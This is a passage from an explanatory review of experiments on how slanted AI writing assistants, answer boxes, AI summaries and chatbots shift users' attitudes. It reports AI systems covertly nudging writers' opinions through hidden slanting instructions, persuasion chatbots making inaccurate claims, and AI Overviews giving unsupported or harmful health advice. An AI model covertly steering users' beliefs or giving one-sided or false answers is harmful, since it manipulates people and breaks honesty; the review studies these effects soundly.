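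These descriptions probably overstate the change. The judges rated sentences, not paragraphs, and the figures come from a logistic regression, which normally produces a ratio of odds. The odds are the share of sentences that argue one side divided by the share that do not. With 38% of sentences critical, the odds are 38/62, or 0.61. Doubling the odds to 1.23 raises the share to 55%. For favourable sentences, doubling the odds raises the share from 28% to about 44%.

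Another measure in the study supports this reading. The researchers scored each critical sentence as −1, each favourable sentence as +1 and all others as 0. With each assistant, the average score differed from the control group's by about 0.29. If the share of critical sentences had doubled to 76%, the average would have moved by at least 0.42. A rise to 55% fits the measured difference if favourable sentences fell to about 16%. Each assistant therefore seems to have added 16 or 17 percentage points to the share of sentences on its side, which is still a considerable effect, about half a standard deviation.

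Participants with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences entirely themselves. They wrote another 25% jointly with it, usually by starting a sentence and accepting the rest, and took 11.5% whole from its suggestions. About a quarter of participants accepted no suggestions, while one in ten let the assistant write more than three quarters of their post. Participants accepted more suggestions when their own views probably matched the assistant's.

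Paid participants have a reason to accept the assistant's suggestions and finish early, so Jakesch and colleagues checked whether the effect depended on how long people spent writing. The average score differed from the control group's by 0.38 among those who took less than 160 seconds, and still by 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

Convenience therefore contributed to the result, but the effect also appeared among people who did not rush. How much convenience contributed is harder to say, because people chose how long to spend and accepting suggestions saves time. The fast group probably included many people who were fast because they had accepted a lot. This analysis also covers only what people wrote, and someone could accept a convenient sentence without believing it.

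### What they said afterwards

The survey tested belief more directly. Of the people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group (d = 0.22). In the control group, 33% said it is not, and the rest were undecided. People who had used the critical assistant moved the other way by a similar amount (d = 0.19). Neither difference is likely to be due to chance.

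In standardised terms, participants' attitudes shifted about two fifths as far as the opinions expressed in their posts. This is roughly what one would expect if the assistant influenced what many participants wrote but changed the minds of only some of them.

The researchers had not asked for opinions before the writing task, so at the end they asked participants what they had thought before the discussion. Even these recollections shifted towards the assistant's side, by 14% of a standard deviation. They are therefore a poor baseline, which weakens any analysis that sorts people by whether they "already" agreed with the assistant. The main comparison isn't affected because it relies on random assignment.

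### Five more topics

Several of the same researchers then ran a larger study with a proper baseline. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers preregistered both, recording their plans before collecting the data.

In the first experiment, 1,485 participants wrote about whether schools and colleges should use standardised tests. As Dolan (2026) explains in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, one group wrote alone. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group had no assistant but read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. All participants then answered a survey that included questions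 on unrelated topics to help disguise its purpose.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote alone, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The assistant also moved people further than the list did.

The second experiment measured how each person's views changed, using opinions its 1,097 participants had given weeks before the writing task. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions came from GPT-4, a more capable model, and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a participant typed "In my view", and the assistant continued that the death penalty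 should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

People who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier opinions towards its side, while the control group did not. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* reports that this shift appeared across all the topics. Warning people about the bias did not reduce the shift.

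The second experiment fills two gaps in the 2023 study. It has a baseline, and the wait of several weeks reduces the risk that the first survey distorted the second. The control group wrote about the same topics and their views didn't change, so neither the passage of time nor writing an essay can explain the shift. The second experiment also covered the death penalty, on which many people have entrenched views, whereas Jakesch and colleagues chose social media partly because few people do.

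### People who accepted nothing

In the first 2026 experiment, about 30% of the people with an assistant accepted none of its words, yet their attitudes also shifted. These people chose to refuse the suggestions, so they may differ from the control group, but the most obvious difference would make the shift look smaller. In 2023, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so a group that refused every suggestion in favour of testing should contain more opponents of testing than the control group does. If the group's average answer was still closer to the assistant's side, the suggestions probably affected people who never used them.

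A reanalysis of the 2023 data suggests that the assistant influences writers through the topics it raises. In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) sorted the suggestions and posts from 1,291 writing sessions into 20 topics. The favourable assistant mostly raised topics such as global connections and access to news, while the critical one raised addiction, bullying and loneliness. People's posts tended to cover the same topics as their assistant's suggestions. For example, addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of its users' text.

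The assistants also influenced some of the sentences people typed themselves. People who saw at least one suggestion on a topic had about 4 times the odds of mentioning it anywhere in the post, and 1.65 times the odds of writing about it in their own words. The second figure is more relevant to people who accepted no suggestions, but it may be too high because the assistant continued whatever the writer had just typed. Somebody already writing about addiction would have seen more suggestions about addiction. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem and shows that the assistants changed which topics people covered.

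Bhat and colleagues also interviewed 19 people right after they wrote with a biased assistant, while replaying the session on screen. Several said that the suggestions interrupted them before they had decided what to say. They then stopped looking for ideas and judged whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another said they would not have thought of misinformation and hate speech without the assistant.

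The timing data fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner than the control group. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds. Based on how often the control group paused, about 72 of those seconds would have been ordinary pauses, so people probably spent at least 37 seconds reading and weighing the suggestions.

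A biased assistant can also provoke opposition. Two of the people interviewed disliked the assistant's opinion so much that they wrote counterarguments. The assistant still chose their subject, but it presumably didn't bring them closer to its view.

### Why would writing change the writer's mind?

The simplest explanation is that the suggestions gave some participants convincing arguments they had not thought of. If so, reading the same arguments in a leaflet would have shifted their views just as much.

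A second possibility is that people persuade themselves. Psychologists have found that arguments people produce or elaborate themselves tend to influence them more than arguments from others. One person interviewed for *Reactive Writers* accepted a general sentence about social media connecting people, felt it needed support, and described personal experiences as evidence. Searching for supporting examples may also leave one side's arguments fresh in people's memory when they answer the survey question, an effect psychologists call biased scanning.

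People may also want their opinions to match what they wrote. In cognitive dissonance, a person feels uncomfortable that their text and their opinion differ, and adjusts the opinion. In self-perception, a person with no firm opinion infers one from what they wrote. Self-perception seems to fit better here, because many people had no settled view on social media and most participants didn't realise that the assistant had influenced them.

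The list of arguments in the 2026 study tested the first explanation. Reading the arguments beforehand moved people less than receiving them as suggestions, though the two should have had the same effect if information alone were responsible. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working biased viewpoints into their own writing. An earlier version of the paper, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, concludes more cautiously that the extra information does not fully explain the effect.

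The cautious version seems right, because the list and the suggestions differed in more than whether people wrote with them. A list is easy to skim, while a suggestion appears exactly where the writer is looking. People read the list before they began, but the suggestions kept appearing during the essay, so they were fresher when people took the survey. The suggestions also responded to each person's draft. The assistant may simply have been better at getting people to take in information. People who read the list also wrote an essay afterward, so they too could have used the arguments and persuaded themselves.

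The comparison therefore weakens the idea that the arguments would have worked equally well in any form. It doesn't distinguish self-persuasion from consistency, since both depend on what people write. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism and listed dissonance, self-perception and biased scanning as candidates. Biased scanning explains the results for people who accepted no suggestions a little more easily, because it requires only that the suggestions brought one side's arguments to mind. Consistency could explain those results only if the suggestions also changed the sentences people wrote themselves. The topic data suggest that this happens, but they don't show whether it happened to the people who accepted no suggestions.

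Jakesch and colleagues offered a different argument against the information account. They would have expected arguments to convince people gradually, but the posts in their study leaned towards the assistant's side from the first sentence. This is weak evidence, because a suggestion could appear at a participant's first pause, early enough to affect the first sentence. A slanted first sentence also does not show that the writer's opinion had already changed.

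Another possible explanation is that participants deferred to the assistant because they saw it as an authority. Only 15% of those whose views it contradicted said it lacked expertise. But in their written comments, participants did not seem to feel obliged to agree with it.

### Limits of the two studies

The researchers deliberately made the assistants strongly biased to test whether this kind of influence is possible at all. Few people use an email program whose suggestions favor one side of the death penalty debate in almost every sentence. A milder slant would presumably have a smaller effect in one sitting. Jakesch and colleagues point out that people use real assistants repeatedly, which could make up for a weaker slant, but each participant in their study used the assistant only once.

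The participants were also paid to write about subjects they had not chosen, and what they wrote had no consequences for them. In 2023 they received $1.50 for a task that took six minutes on average. People writing under their own names to an employer or a newspaper would probably examine suggestions more carefully before accepting them.

Both studies measured opinions soon after the writing, so they can't show how long a shift lasts. They didn't measure behaviour either. Mor Naaman, who worked on both, told Science News that changing the outcome of an election would take only 20,000 people in Pennsylvania. That may be true of a close election, but a half-point shift on a five-point scale is weak evidence of how many people would vote differently.

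The 2023 control group had no assistant, but comparing the two assistants with opposite slants helps test whether simply having help changed people's views. If it had pushed everyone in one direction, it would have enlarged one assistant's effect and reduced the other's. The two effects were 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations, which implies a common push of only about 0.015, with a margin of error of roughly 0.1 either way. The 2026 experiment on standardised testing doesn't allow this check because its assistant argued for only one side.

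Jakesch, Naaman and two other researchers worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication of the first. It does extend the first to new topics and newer models, with a better design.

### Evidence from other teams

In 2026 experiments, other researchers also found that assistants change what people write, but they did not test whether this changed the writers' own attitudes.

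*Contaminated Collaboration* (Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral assistant, which the earlier studies lacked. In a supervised laboratory, 123 university students wrote a career plan for a fictional graduate. The graduates' biographies came in pairs that differed only in name and pronouns. Students wrote without AI, with a chatbot told to consider only the graduate's experience and skills, or with a chatbot told to recommend careers that fit gender stereotypes.

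The researchers measured what share of each essay's sentences described the graduate as independent and ambitious rather than warm and cooperative. Without AI, the share was 11.7 percentage points higher for men than for women. The gap was 3.2 points with the neutral chatbot and 24.2 with the biased one. The biased chatbot therefore widened the gap by 12.5 points compared with writing alone, but by 21 points compared with the neutral chatbot, so the estimated effect of a slant can depend heavily on the choice of control group. These figures are imprecise because the groups were small, with about 20 essays for each combination of chatbot and gender.

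An assistant's bias does not always carry over into the text. Hossain and colleagues describe an earlier German-language experiment by Wambsganss and colleagues in which students' peer reviews showed no gender bias after AI assistance, probably because the suggestions had no measurable bias. They also cite work by Baumler and Daumé in which people wrote stories with single-word suggestions. Stereotypes persisted even when the suggestions ran against them, so writers do not automatically adopt an assistant's slant.

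Assistants without a deliberate slant can still change a text's position. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and randomly gave 55 of them access to a chatbot. Essays by people who relied on it heavily were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. But those people had chosen to rely on it, and people with no strong opinion may be more willing to let a chatbot write for them, so the chatbot may not have caused the whole difference.

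A much larger study, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues' *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), found a change in the opposite direction. British adults wrote paragraphs on political issues and then received an AI version of each, which they could edit until it reflected their opinion. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, judged the writers of the AI versions to be 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on a 100-point scale.

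The two results are compatible because Röttger and colleagues gave the model each writer's position, which it could amplify, while people in the happiness study could ask for an essay without having taken a side.

The writers in the British study edited the AI's text only 23% of the time and preferred it to their own paragraph in 63% of cases, most often because they felt it expressed their opinion better. If people do adjust their opinions to fit their text, an ordinary assistant might make them surer of what they already thought. The 2023 and 2026 experiments instead moved people towards a side that somebody else had chosen.

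Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI only after writing down his own thoughts. The British results give this habit some support, at least for the text. Across the 20 impressions that readers rated on a 100-point scale, the AI version differed from the writer's own paragraph by 10.5 points on average when the model had only a numerical rating of the writer's opinion, and by 4.8 points when it had a full paragraph to rewrite. However, when Abdulhai and colleagues had models revise student essays written in 2021, the models altered the meaning even when told to correct only the grammar.

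## Do answer boxes and AI summaries change attitudes?

Answer boxes and AI summaries can influence people who don't write anything or open any results. Google began placing answer boxes above its search results in 2014 and now also shows AI summaries, called AI Overviews. In experiments on both formats, one-sided text moved attitudes towards its side. In the most detailed experiment on AI summaries, the shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation in each direction. The effects on what people intend to do and which policies they support are less certain than that study's headline results suggest.

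### Answer boxes and voice assistants

Epstein and three colleagues ran three experiments with 1,736 Americans for *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, published in 2022. The first two used the Kadoodle search engine and the same Australian candidates as the American ranking experiments, so participants again knew almost nothing about the candidates.

In the first experiment, 421 people searched results slanted toward one candidate, and about half also saw an answer box that openly favored the same candidate. One box began "Julia Gillard is the better candidate". The second experiment, with 177 people, put a similar box above results that alternated between the candidates, so only the box was slanted. A control group saw the alternating results without a box.

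The third experiment replaced the results page with Dyslexa, an imitation of Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. Its 1,138 participants chose one, four or six questions from a list of ten about Scott Morrison and Bill Shorten, the candidates in Australia's 2019 election, and heard an answer to each. The answers all favoured the same candidate, except in two groups, where the second answer favoured the opponent to disguise the slant.

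The table leaves out the control groups. Its last column shows how far people moved on an 11-point scale running from one candidate to the other.

| What people saw or heard | People | VMP | Rise in percentage points | Shift on 11-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slanted results, no box | 208 | 44.1% | 22 | 1.96 |
| Slanted results and matching box | 213 | 48.7% | 27 | 1.89 |
| Balanced results and slanted box | 119 | 38.6% | 14 to 19 | 0.89 |
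| One spoken answer | 142 | 43.8% | 23 | 1.09 |
| Four spoken answers | 153 | 59.5% | 31 | 2.42 |
| Four, with the second for the opponent | 156 | 59.2% | 27 | 1.48 |
| Six spoken answers | 145 | 65.8% | 34 | 2.46 |
| Six, with the second for the opponent | 154 | 50.0% | 27 to 29 | 2.06 |

The percentage-point figures are reconstructed from VMP, which the paper gives for each group as a whole and separately for those who noticed bias and those who did not. Usually only one set of whole-number vote counts fits all three values. For the slanted box above balanced results, the counts that fit imply a rise of 14 points. The researchers' own conversion, which assumes that the candidates started level, gives about 19.

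A biased answer box did not significantly add to the effect of the biased results beneath it, and people who saw the box moved slightly less on the 11-point scale than those who did not. The paper's discussion nevertheless describes the box as increasing the impact of the results. The researchers suggest that the slanted results may already have persuaded most of the people who were open to persuasion. The box may still have had a modest extra effect.

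The box shifted votes when the results were balanced, with a VMP of 38.6%, but the standardised shift on the 11-point scale was only 0.26. Ratings of the candidates' likeability and trustworthiness did not move significantly in favour of the recommended candidate. People who had no opinion may simply have repeated the recommendation they had just read, which would make the vote a poor measure of belief.

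Epstein and colleagues calculate that answer boxes could shift more than 2.9 million votes in a US election with 150 million voters. This assumes that a tenth of voters are undecided and, like the 2015 estimate of winning margins, that all undecided voters see content favouring the same candidate.

The voice assistant produced larger shifts, partly because its answers contained almost everything participants knew about the candidates' policies. In one answer, the favoured candidate wanted a stronger relationship with the United States while the opponent wanted more trade with Russia and China. The researchers used nearly identical answers for both candidates and swapped the names. An American who chose the candidate friendlier to the United States drew a reasonable conclusion from what might be false information. No group read the same claims as text, so the experiment can't show whether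 a spoken answer is more persuasive than a written one.

This experiment also shows that VMP can miss a difference. Among people who asked four questions, having one answer favor the opponent lowered VMP only from 59.5% to 59.2%, but it reduced the shift on the 11-point scale from 2.42 points to 1.48.

### Featured snippets on debated topics

"Featured snippet" is Google's name for an answer box that quotes a web page. In *Investigating the Influence of Featured Snippets on User Attitudes*, Bink, Schwarz and colleagues (2023) tested snippets about school uniforms, intellectual property rights and whether obesity is a disease. They admitted only people with neutral or mild views, and 182 completed the study.

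For each topic, the researchers chose four strongly slanted results, two on each side, and always placed them in the top four positions. They displayed one of the four as the featured snippet. Every page therefore had arguments for and against, and participants could open any result, but only 18% opened one.

On a seven-point scale, people who saw a favourable snippet moved 0.55 points towards the proposal, and people who saw an opposing one moved 0.28 points away from it. The standardised difference between the two groups was 0.70. Because every version contained the same four leading results, the snippet's prominence probably caused the gap, though the order of the other results also varied. The study had no group without a snippet, so it can't show how much either snippet changed attitudes compared with an ordinary results page.

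The snippets may also have influenced people's reasons. Bink and colleagues sorted arguments into seven types, such as moral, economic and practical. Of the 99 people who gave a usable explanation and had not already used the snippet's type of argument, 32% adopted it afterwards. The researchers compared this with the roughly 14% expected if all seven types were equally likely. That is a weak benchmark, because some arguments come to mind more easily on a given topic. A better comparison would have been how often people used the same type of argument after seeing a different snippet.

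Snippets can also mislead people on factual questions. In an earlier experiment with 96 people, *Featured Snippets and their Influence on Users’ Credibility Judgements* (Bink, Zimmerman and Elsweiler, 2022) found that incorrect snippets on health questions could leave people with a false belief, even when they had initially believed otherwise.

### AI summaries of health debates

An AI summary can draw on a whole page of search results and present one side as an overview. To test the effect, Xu and colleagues recruited 2,004 US adults in April 2025 and showed each a mock results page about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified foods.

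Every page had twelve results in random order: four on benefits, four on harms and four neutral. About 400 people saw only these results. The others also saw a summary of around 100 words, either at the top of the page or in the middle. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the summaries, and the researchers had told it to stress either benefits or harms. Participants then rated the product or practice, said how likely they were to use it, and answered a question about policy.

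All three outcomes used six-point scales. The table compares each type of summary with no summary, combining the two positions.

| Outcome | Summary stressing benefits | Summary stressing harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.38 (d = 0.25) | −0.40 (d = 0.27) |
| Behavioural intention | +0.15 (d = 0.09), not significant | −0.35 (d = 0.21) |
| Policy support | +0.06 (d = 0.04), not significant | −0.34 (d = 0.23) |

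The benefit and harm summaries clearly shifted attitudes in opposite directions, each moving the average by almost 8% of the length of the scale. The gap between the two groups was about 15% of the scale, close to the 14% gap between Bink and colleagues' two groups. The standardized effect (d) was smaller here because attitudes in a general sample vary more than changes in attitude among people with mild views.

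Xu and colleagues conclude that summaries also shifted intentions and policy support, but their main test was whether the benefit and harm summaries, taken together, differed from no summary. A strong effect of one type can make that joint result significant even if the other did little. Here, the harm summaries significantly shifted both outcomes, but the benefit summaries alone did not.

The researchers registered a plan to compare each type of summary with the control group, then later switched to the joint test. They explain that it fits their hypothesis better and has more statistical power. That is a reasonable argument for testing whether summaries have any effect, but it doesn't support a claim about benefit summaries in particular.

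The effects of warnings and benefits did not differ significantly in size on any outcome, so the results don't show that warnings are more persuasive. Averaging across both directions gives a d of about 0.26 for attitudes, 0.15 for intentions and 0.14 for policy support, which is probably the fairest summary of the results.

The policy result is also hard to interpret because the paper describes its scale as measuring support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk, yet scores fell after people read about harms. This matches the paper's conclusion only if the researchers reversed the scale so that higher scores meant less support.

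Summaries of harms moved attitudes slightly more at the top of the page than in the middle, by 0.26 points (d = 0.17). For summaries of benefits, the difference was 0.15 points and not significant. The study found no effect of placement on intentions or policy support, but the researchers had chosen the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.2 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed smaller ones.

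Going by the group averages, summaries in the middle still moved attitudes by about 0.3 points in either direction, compared with about 0.5 for those at the top.

### What the summary added

The researchers generated the summaries from the headlines and short descriptions on the page, and they state that the summaries added no new information. In principle, everyone had access to the same facts, but the summaries repeated one side of them and presented it as an overview.

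Some people who saw a summary probably read it instead of part of the balanced list below it. People who saw a summary spent an average of 99 seconds on the page, 13 seconds more than the control group, but reading 100 words typically takes about 25 seconds. Xu and colleagues found no significant differences in reading time across the five groups, but if all the summary groups are combined, a difference of this size is unlikely to be due to chance.

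Benefit summaries changed attitudes and intentions more among people who were less familiar with the topic, which is consistent with the search ranking experiments. Familiarity made no significant difference to the effect of harm summaries. In four of the six combinations of summary type and outcome, effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. These analyses were exploratory. Participants also rated their familiarity and trust after seeing the page, so a summary could have changed both ratings, for example by making people feel better informed.

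*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) found the opposite pattern for trust. The experiment gave people AI search answers for or against ranked-choice voting, in which voters rank the candidates, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and flattery had a smaller effect of its own. People with more prior trust in AI were less susceptible to the slant, while those who held what psychologists call the machine heuristic, roughly the belief that machines are more objective than people, were more susceptible. "Trust in AI" may therefore be too broad a measure to predict who will be influenced. Slanted answers shifted views in both experiments, though people who already knew about ranked-choice voting were less affected.

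Xu and colleagues showed participants a fixed page for a question somebody else had asked. Participants did no searching themselves, could not open the results, and saw invented web addresses in place of familiar sources. Someone who wants to know whether raw milk is safe for a child might check a health agency's website, which would probably weaken the effect of a one-sided summary. Someone in a hurry might read only the summary, which could strengthen its effect. The researchers recognise these limits and have since run a study with clickable results.

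The experiment also did not test a balanced summary. It shows that a one-sided summary changes attitudes compared with a balanced list of results, but not how a summary covering both sides would affect them.

### How reliable are real AI summaries?

In the experiment, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to write one-sided summaries, so it didn't test whether people see such summaries in ordinary searches. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) compared Google's ordinary results, its AI Overviews and its chatbot Gemini on 14,212 queries. It warns that overviews may take a stance on high-stakes questions. The AI answers also varied more than ordinary results when searches were repeated or slightly reworded, so two people with the same question may read different answers.

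Evidence on news is more reassuring. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) found that AI summaries of news articles were generally less biased than the originals. However, a minority of neutral articles got summaries that leaned toward their outlet's politics. For neutral articles from right-leaning outlets, 9% of summaries leaned right and 1% leaned left. For those from left-leaning outlets, 6% leaned left and almost none leaned right. The articles themselves may account for some of this.

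A summary can be one-sided without misrepresenting its sources. The experiment's summary of raw milk's benefits drew on the search results below it but left out the warnings about dangerous bacteria. Audits that check summaries against their sources detect unsupported claims but would not detect this kind of slant.

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) ran the largest such audit covered here, *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. They entered 55,393 trending US searches into Google in March and April 2026 and received 7,583 overviews. A language model split the overviews into factual claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages the overview cited. Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked consistent support. The cited pages did not mention 7.0% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, and conflicted with one another on 1.4%. With about 13 claims in a typical overview, 58% of overviews had at least one unsupported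 claim.

Human reviewers agreed with the model on 98 of 100 sampled verdicts, but the true rate could be lower than 11% because the researchers did not collect text from social media and video sites, which some overviews cited. They calculate that if those sites supported every disputed claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%.

That adjustment seems too generous. Under the study's rules, a claim counts as unsupported if one cited page contradicts it, even if another supports it. Reclassifying only the claims that no collected page mentioned gives a rate of about 6.7%. Pages that change quickly, such as weather forecasts, also inflated the total, because they might have changed between when the overview appeared and when the researchers visited them.

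The unsupported rate was lower on health (5.2%) and politics (6.3%) than overall. A later audit of health questions, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), found much worse results. The researchers submitted 3,611 questions to Google in September 2026, and overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. After correcting for errors by their checking software, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that carried a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head, and the overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

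The two audits measured different things, so Google's health summaries did not necessarily get worse between April and September. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used popular searches, often only a few words long, and accepted support from any page the overview cited. Agnoli and colleagues used detailed questions from a test of medical chatbots, with a median length of 31 words, and checked each statement against the citations attached to it. A true statement with the wrong link could therefore pass the first audit, if another cited page supported it, but fail the second. The checking software also agreed with human coders less often in the second audit, on 81 of 100 statements.

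Agnoli and colleagues also had a language model grade the overviews against criteria written by doctors. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. An overview lost points for leaving out advice that a doctor would want included, so these scores do not translate into error rates. More worryingly, on questions for which the doctors had listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, 22.2% of overviews made such a claim.

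Overviews whose sources better supported their statements were no more accurate by the doctors' criteria, so checking the citations may not reveal bad advice. People also have less contact with the sources. In a field experiment described by ProMarket, AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 39.8%.

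## Do chatbot answers change what users believe?

Unlike a short AI summary, a chatbot can respond to a user's follow-up questions and objections. In experiments, chatbots instructed to argue for one side have moved attitudes by as much as 13 points on a 100-point scale. Chatbots that only answer questions seem to have much smaller effects, and one careful test with recent models detected none. On factual questions about politics, people who used a chatbot learned about as much as people who searched the web.

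### Three kinds of experiment

In persuasion experiments, researchers tell a chatbot to change the participant's mind. In slanted-answer experiments, the chatbot helps with a task, such as learning about a policy, while a hidden instruction makes it favour one side. In default-answer experiments, researchers add no slant and measure how the chatbot's ordinary answers affect beliefs.

Only slanted-answer and default-answer experiments directly test how answers influence users. A person who asks a chatbot how a tax works wants an explanation, and the system normally has no instruction to win an argument. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and document work made up 89.5% of the political messages people sent to AI systems. A persuasion experiment is closer to a conversation with a campaigner. It shows how far a chatbot could change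 people's views if whoever controlled it wanted to, so it is better evidence about possible misuse than about everyday use.

### Chatbots told to persuade

In the largest persuasion experiments, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, 2025) tested 19 language models on 707 political issues with 76,977 participants in the UK. Additional training for persuasion raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. These are relative increases, not percentage points. Larger models and messages tailored to the individual made less difference.

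The methods that made models more persuasive worked mainly by making them supply more information. The researchers checked 466,769 claims and found that these methods also made the models less accurate. A model told to produce as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones, so this finding doesn't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring. Neither customised nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

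In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Nature, 2025), Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with chatbots could change people's views of candidates in national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that the US experiment had more than 2,000 participants. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after talking for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured her. The change was small, and most of these voters still preferred Trump, but it came from a single conversation about two of the best-known politicians in the world.

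According to The Spokesman-Review, chatbots arguing for right-leaning politicians made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for left-leaning ones. The researchers used an AI tool to check the claims, so errors in its checks could explain part of the difference.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* measured the effect of newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Participants rated a UK policy proposal, exchanged messages with a person or an AI, and rated it again. In the first study, members of the public moved attitudes 4.7 points further than a chat about an unrelated topic did. Elite competitive debaters, who had time to prepare and cash bonuses for success, moved them 8.3 points further. The AI's effect was 4.6 points larger than the debaters', which puts it at about 13 points. In the first two studies, 48% of the people who initially opposed a proposal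 supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its effect fell by 4.2 points and it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching. The AI's lead over people therefore seems to come from how much it could write, but most of its effect does not, because the restricted AI still moved attitudes by nearly 10 points.

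Information is less useful for changing behaviour than for changing attitudes. In the second petition experiment described earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues found that telling a chatbot to rely on information about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst way to get signatures.

Chatbots can make people's beliefs more or less accurate, depending on which side they argue. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand found that conversations with AI weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. In 2026, Costello and colleagues reported that language models can also convince people that conspiracy theories are true.

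### A hidden slant

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, tested chatbots that were meant to help users. They recruited 149 Democrats and 150 Republicans and randomly gave each a liberal, conservative or neutral version of GPT-3.5, without telling them it might be biased. The slant, created by hidden text added to each message, was strong. On a standard political questionnaire, the neutral version declined to take a position on 76% of questions, the conservative version on 6% and the liberal version on none.

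In one task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two obscure topics, one that conservatives usually support, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end by divorce, and one that liberals usually support, such as the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against illegal trade in wildlife. Participants rated their opinions on a seven-point scale before and after using the chatbot. They used it much like a search engine, and about 81% of their opening questions just asked what the topic was.

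The table shows the study's regression coefficients as odds ratios. A ratio of 2 means that the slanted model doubled the odds of a larger shift toward its slant, compared with the neutral model.

| Topic usually supported by | Participants | Effect of liberal model | Effect of conservative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservatives | Democrats | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Conservatives | Republicans | 2.2 | Not significant |
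| Liberals | Democrats | Not significant | 4.2 |
| Liberals | Republicans | Not significant | 4.1 |

People moved towards a model's side even when it opposed their party's. Republicans who got the conservative model on a conservative topic probably could not move much further towards its side, because many already agreed with it.

The liberal model had no effect on liberal topics because the neutral model had already moved both parties in a liberal direction, leaving little for the liberal model to add. This might mean that the "neutral" model leaned left, or that people who had never heard of the Lacey Act learned what it does and approved of it. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because it had no group that learned about the topics in some other way.

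In the other task, participants acted as a city's mayor and divided money between education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They submitted a first plan to the chatbot, received its comments, discussed them and made a final decision. Democrats who worked with the conservative model cut education's share of the budget by 5.7 percentage points and welfare's by 2.7, and gave the money to public safety and veterans. Republicans who worked with the liberal model did the reverse, adding 5.0 points to education and 3.4 to welfare. Each group moved about 8.4% of the budget in total.

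These figures are changes from the first plan to the final one. Of the 16 comparisons with the neutral model (two parties, two slants and four spending areas), 12 were statistically significant, six for each party.

The budget task resembles asking for advice more than looking something up. Nearly half the participants asked the chatbot for its opinion on the allocation, compared with about 6% in the topic task. Someone playing mayor for ten minutes, with no real city to answer to, may also accept a suggestion that a real mayor would want to check. UW News' *With just a few messages, biased AI chatbots swayed people’s political views* (2025) reports that the biased chatbots often worked by changing how they framed a topic, so a slanted answer could contain nothing false.

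Smaller experiments had similar results. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) found that chatbots that framed the question around particular values changed people's choices about defence spending, compared with a neutral chatbot. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that always disagreed with them, always agreed or gave both sides. Opinions changed for 59% of people whose chatbot always disagreed and 31% of those whose chatbot gave both sides. Each group had fewer than 30 people, so the estimated difference is imprecise.

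### Moral advice

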